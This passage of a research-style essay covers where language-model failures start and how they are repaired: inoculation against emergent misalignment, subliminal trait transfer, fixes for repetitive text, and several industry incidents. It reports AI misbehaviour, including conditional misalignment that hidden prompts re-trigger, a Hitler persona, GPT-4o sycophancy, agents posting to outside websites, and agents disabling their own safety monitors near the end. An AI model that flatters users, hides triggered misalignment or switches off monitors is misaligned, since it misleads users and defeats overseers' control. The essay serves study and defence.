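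Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared inoculation with four other defences in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Inoculation worked better in a model with 32 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they found that inoculation also interfered with learning the narrow behaviour. Their best overall method added ordinary examples whose answers were likely under an aligned model and unlikely under misaligned models. But this is also a form of dilution, so it might hide misalignment in the same way.

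Inoculation changes the training data, where the failure starts, but keeps all the harmful answers that cause it. It therefore removes the origin of the failure only if that origin is the pairing of a harmful answer with an innocent request, rather than the answers themselves. The controls support describing the origin as the pairing, and this description is also more useful to a developer deciding what to change.

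### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation can leave conditional misalignment too. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under some system prompts, including one that told the model it wrote insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could have the same effect. When they told an inoculated GPT-4.1 "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave misaligned answers, but the original model did not. Training on the classroom control data also left some conditional misalignment. When the prompt mentioned preparing material for a class, GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

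The most extreme case mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Those 90 answers shared an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained on this data said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Inoculating the model during training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this rate to 1 per cent or less in most training runs. But restoring the instruction when the model was questioned raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so these results show that inoculation can leave strong triggers, but not that it usually does.

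*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring back the behaviour if it produced internal representations close to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did.

Developers therefore need to test a repair with prompts that resemble the bad training data, and they are unlikely to guess the right prompts if they don't know what that data was. Knowing the origin helps them check whether the repair worked, even if it doesn't determine which repair to use.

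How much the remaining misalignment matters depends on how often people supply the cue. Take the GPT-4o model trained on 20 per cent insecure code, and suppose it never misbehaves without the coding format. If one prompt in twenty has that format, about 1.1 per cent of answers will be misaligned. In a coding tool where nearly every prompt has it, the rate will be about 22 per cent. (The test questions invite misaligned answers, so the rates in ordinary use would probably be lower.)

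An overall rate can also hide changes in particular behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found large shifts in some of them, even in models with a low overall rate.

### The model's own answers and its reasoning

Most of these experiments were off-policy, meaning that the model learned from answers it had not written. Dubiński and colleagues tested on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers. They had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions while following an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same prompt. When they repeated the prompt at test time, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's wrong answers. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt no longer triggered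 any misalignment.

This makes sense if inoculation works by accounting for the bad answers in advance. The prompt alone had already made GPT-4.1 write them, so training had little left to change. But on-policy training did not clearly reduce conditional misalignment in Qwen3-32B, though it did in DeepSeek-V3.1.

Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers that Qwen3-32B had written after reasoning that the user wanted an incorrect answer. With the inoculation prompt, 3.1 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned when the training data included this reasoning and 6.3 per cent when the researchers removed it. The figure was 18.4 per cent in an earlier experiment where Qwen had not reasoned at all. The reasoning probably acts as a longer inoculation, because it gives an innocent explanation for each wrong answer.

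These results may explain why inoculation has done better in practice. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic uses it in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. The models in that study wrote out their reasoning and were trained with reinforcement learning, presumably on their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

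Developers can also add the instruction to only some of the training examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept it on the examples that contained the unwanted trait and gave the others a variety of ordinary prompts. On average, this made the trait less likely to appear afterwards than putting the instruction on every example did.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

A careful reader could have found the flaws in the insecure code. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published this work in 2026 too.

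*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

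The preference for cats clearly comes from the data, because students trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference don't acquire it. But a filter that looks for mentions of cats won't find any, because the lists contain only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its weights toward the teacher's. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights. This suggests that training a student from a different base model could fix the problem without changing the data.

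*Beyond Owls* (2026) supports this with a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher trained to count letters passed on some of that ability through its answers to unrelated questions, but only to a student built from the same model. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as its control's 9.3 per cent.

However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that teacher and student do not strictly need to start from the same model. They trained many small Pythia students on number lists. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, only 19 per cent of students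 favoured the animal more than any control did, and the median rise was 0.8 points. The largest rise in this second group was still 61 points, so changing the base model lowers the risk without removing it.

Changing the base model may help less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way to train small models. In this setting, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some from different families.

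Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did produce it by fine-tuning all the weights of a small model. The effect can also depend on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves 50 per cent of the time with the system prompt from its training and 13 per cent of the time without it, compared with 9 per cent before training. Testing only without that prompt would have missed most of the effect, just as testing with plain questions missed conditional misalignment.

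Attribution might find the responsible numbers, since it measures their effect on the model instead of their meaning. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, with mixed results. Training a Qwen model on only the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens reproduced the whole preference for dogs, but the scores were less accurate for elephants. In Olmo 3, ranking whole lists of numbers barely worked, except for dogs.

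The most reliable way to find the individual tokens responsible was to look for places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. This requires access to those other teachers, and a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for is unlikely to have it. But a developer who knows which model wrote the lists, and has reason to distrust that model, can discard all the lists without finding the responsible tokens.

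## Failures that start in decoding or in the product

Failures that start in decoding or the product can be hard to trace, although they should be easier to trace than failures that start in training, because changes to decoding or the product need no retraining. In 2019, two groups of researchers traced the same failure, repetitive text, to different stages, and each group fixed it at the stage it blamed.

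### Two explanations for repetitive text

When GPT-2 continued a news story about stranded whales, it kept writing that strandings had risen by more than 50 per cent in the past year. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed decoding methods that look for the most probable text. With greedy decoding, 74 per cent of 5,000 passages ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.3 per cent of passages by people. Sampling from the model's full probability distribution got rid of the repetition but produced nonsense, including an animal called an "umidauda".

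A small example shows why both methods fail. Suppose a model is continuing a story after the line "We're going to crash" and has to choose the first word of the next sentence.

| Next word | Model's probability | With nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| We | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| He | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Then | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Thousands of unsuitable words, together | 0.05 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks "We", and the model will then probably repeat the rest of the sentence. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more likely. Ordinary sampling picks "We" only 40 per cent of the time, but it also picks an unsuitable word 5 per cent of the time, so a 200-word passage would almost certainly contain at least one.

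Their repair, nucleus sampling, ranks the words by probability and keeps the smallest group at the top whose total reaches a threshold. With the threshold here at 0.9, the first three words total only 0.85, so the decoder also keeps the fourth, discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of the four it kept. If the model had given one word a probability of 0.97, the decoder would have kept only that word. The share of passages ending in loops was 0.36 per cent at a threshold of 0.95, almost the same as for human writing.

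Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that the fault lay in the training objective, which gives repeated words too much probability. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = −log p(correct word) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every word c already in the passage, except the correct next word, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the correct word in the example is "He" and α is 1, the penalty for "We" is −log(1 − 0.40), or 0.51. It falls to 0.11 if training lowers the probability of "We" to 0.10. Greedy decoding would then choose another word, and the loop would not start. In a short second phase, the model wrote its own continuations, and the researchers penalised any words in a repeated sequence.

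The table combines their results for both repairs and shows the percentage of four-word sequences that were duplicates. Beam search resembles greedy decoding but keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable complete text.

| Training | Greedy | Beam search | Nucleus sampling at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2 | 52.3 | 1.5 |
| Unlikelihood, both phases | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.07 |

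The figure for human text was 0.6 per cent. Compared with greedy decoding and the ordinary loss, changing only the decoding removed 97 per cent of the repetition, and changing only the training removed 87 per cent. As with smoking and alcohol in the cancer example, the shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the loops need both causes. With both changes, the model repeated itself less than people do, which may be too little, since people sometimes repeat a phrase for good reason.

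Welleck and colleagues also had people compare the two repairs. Crowdworkers preferred unlikelihood training with beam search to nucleus sampling in 47 of 80 comparisons, which could be chance. Other language researchers made the same choice in 30 of 36.

Their other evidence against the training objective is less convincing. When the model was given human text, its top prediction repeated one of the preceding 128 words 62 per cent of the time, while the actual next word did so only 49 per cent of the time. Even a perfect model could show such a gap. If a repeat has a 40 per cent chance and six other words have 10 per cent each, the repeat is always the top prediction, although people write something else 60 per cent of the time.

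The choice between the repairs depends partly on the task. Random sampling suits stories better than translation, where the source text leaves little freedom. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) reports that sampling methods failed to produce high-quality text in such tasks. But a developer with a finished model can add nucleus sampling without any further training.

Nucleus sampling is still in use. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) says Claude typically uses it with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which discards far less of the probability than the 0.95 that worked best for GPT-2. Modern models also have much more training, including post-training that rewards good answers, so sampling may not be the only thing that keeps them from looping.

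The nonsense that nucleus sampling prevents also originates partly in the model. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) traces some of the errors to the model's last layer, which can produce only certain combinations of probabilities. The paper proves that discarding tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur. The decoder can therefore correct these errors without any change to the layer that causes them.

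### Three faults in running Claude

According to Anthropic's report, errors outside the model's weights made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025. One error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers, this rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour. A second error gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

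The third fault was in token selection. To save time, Claude's decoder used an approximate search for the most probable tokens. The compiler for Google's TPU chips, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had a fault that sometimes made this search miss the most probable token. The decoder could therefore exclude the right token even when the model had given it a very high probability.

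An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. Anthropic's engineers added it in December 2024, after noticing that the most probable token occasionally disappeared. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, fixed that, and removed the workaround in August. The mismatch was a real cause, but the approximate search could also make the token disappear, and only the workaround had guarded against that.

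The engineers first went back to the old code, even for Sonnet 4, where they suspected the fault but could not reproduce it. They then switched to an exact search as a lasting fix, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

The evidence that the repairs worked is weak. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, reported no ongoing problems on 12 September. But the company's usual benchmarks had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so good scores after the repairs would prove little. Anthropic has since built more sensitive tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objects that the test for the compiler fault only prints its results, and that the company relies on broad evaluations where it needs automatic tests of the code.

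### Old instructions in Grok

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update the night before had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI stopped Grok from replying.

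xAI then ran ablations on the instructions and blamed three passages. These told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of causing offence, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same tone. The lasting repair was to remove the old code and restructure the system, and xAI also published the new system prompt.

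xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. The ablations cannot support that. They suggest that Grok would not have behaved this way without the instructions, but a model with different training might have had the same instructions and still refused to praise Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, argues that Grok's training probably played a part. Czopek also points out that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The statement that Engadget quotes includes no rates of offensive replies before or after the repair.

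### Overlapping changes in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to the software around the model in its coding assistant. The first reduced the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program seem frozen. The company reversed it after users said they preferred better answers.

The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its edits and began to repeat itself. Neither nucleus sampling nor unlikelihood training would have helped with this kind of repetition. The engineers corrected the code after taking more than a week to find the bug, which had passed human and automated code reviews.

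The third change was itself a downstream repair. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Weeks of testing showed no harm. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. They found that the instruction lowered performance on one test by 3 per cent, and withdrew it.

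A correct repair can seem to fail while another fault remains. The first reversal came on 7 April, three days before the engineers fixed the fault that deleted reasoning, so someone who was still getting poor answers on 8 April could have concluded that the amount of reasoning had never mattered.

### Why going back works

The next table lists the seven faults in Claude and Grok. The second column gives the time from the start of each fault to its first repair.

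| Fault | Time | First repair | Further repair or precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: wrong servers | 30 days | Correct the routing | Constant quality checks on live systems |
| Claude: stray characters | 8 days | Undo the change | Tests for unexpected characters |
| Claude: missing tokens (Haiku 3.5) | About 10 days | Undo the change | Exact search |
| Grok: old instructions | 16 hours | Stop replies | Remove the instructions |
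| Claude Code: less reasoning | 34 days | Undo the change | Higher default for the newest model |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 15 days | Correct the code | Better automated code review |
| Claude Code: word limits | 4 days | Undo the change | Wider tests of every prompt change |

Each fault began with a recent, separate change that the company could still reverse, so these cases come close to meeting the five conditions for removing a failure at its origin. Engineers also have the version from before the change, which is a working example of the same product without the cause. They rarely have such an example for a fault in the training data.

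Reverting an update doesn't require a precise trace either, because engineers only need to know which update introduced the fault, not which line of code. This is why Anthropic could act on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the problem. Most of the delay in the table came from noticing the fault and finding the change responsible. The drawback is that reverting loses the improvement the change was meant to bring, such as shorter waits in Claude Code.

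These cases probably make reversal look more reliable than it is. The companies involved wrote the accounts. They choose what to publish and can most easily explain the faults they have already fixed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not acknowledge that its agents had written to outside websites until outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a disused wiki. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft European code asks developers to analyse the root causes of incidents, but that some reporting processes remain underdeveloped.

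### User ratings as a reward

A GPT-4o update from April 2025 is a harder test, because that fault was in the weights. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

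OpenAI did all this before it had a settled explanation. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

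The failure therefore spanned two stages. A button in the product collected the ratings, and training with an objective that included them changed the model's weights. Removing the button afterwards would not have changed the model. Reverting to the earlier version still worked because OpenAI had kept the old weights and did not need to retrain. A company that has kept a good earlier version can reverse a fault in training almost as easily as a fault in the product.

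But OpenAI could not learn from the old weights how to train the next version. OpenAI names changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Just three changes can be combined in eight ways, and fully separating their effects would require a trained model for each combination. Neither account describes such an experiment.

The ratings also help to explain why OpenAI released the update. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and the company trusted the trial. It was judging the model partly by whether users liked the answers, and relying on that measure in training had helped cause the sycophancy. The hospital that checked its classifier against faulty cost records had the same problem. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block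 a release. Neither account gives a sycophancy score before or after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much the change to the system prompt achieved. The return to the old model needs less proof, because people had used it before the update.

### A habit that outlived its cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that the company could not easily fix. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often, usually in metaphors. Later models used it even more. OpenAI eventually noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin".

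The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to teach this personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when training with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt. OpenAI then used some of the models' own answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit.

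OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many goblins. Reverting to a model from before GPT-5.1 to get rid of a verbal tic would have meant losing several generations of improvement.

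OpenAI made two repairs. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction about goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Without the trace, OpenAI could not have known which reward to remove. OpenAI's report gives no figures for a model trained entirely after these changes, and it does not fully explain why the reward favoured goblins.

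Sometimes a developer has neither an explanation for a failure nor a known change to undo. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding work in October 2026. OpenAI does not know whether the agents followed their instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might be enough in the first case, but in the second they might only make the evasion harder to notice. Putting the monitors where agents cannot switch them off would help in either case.
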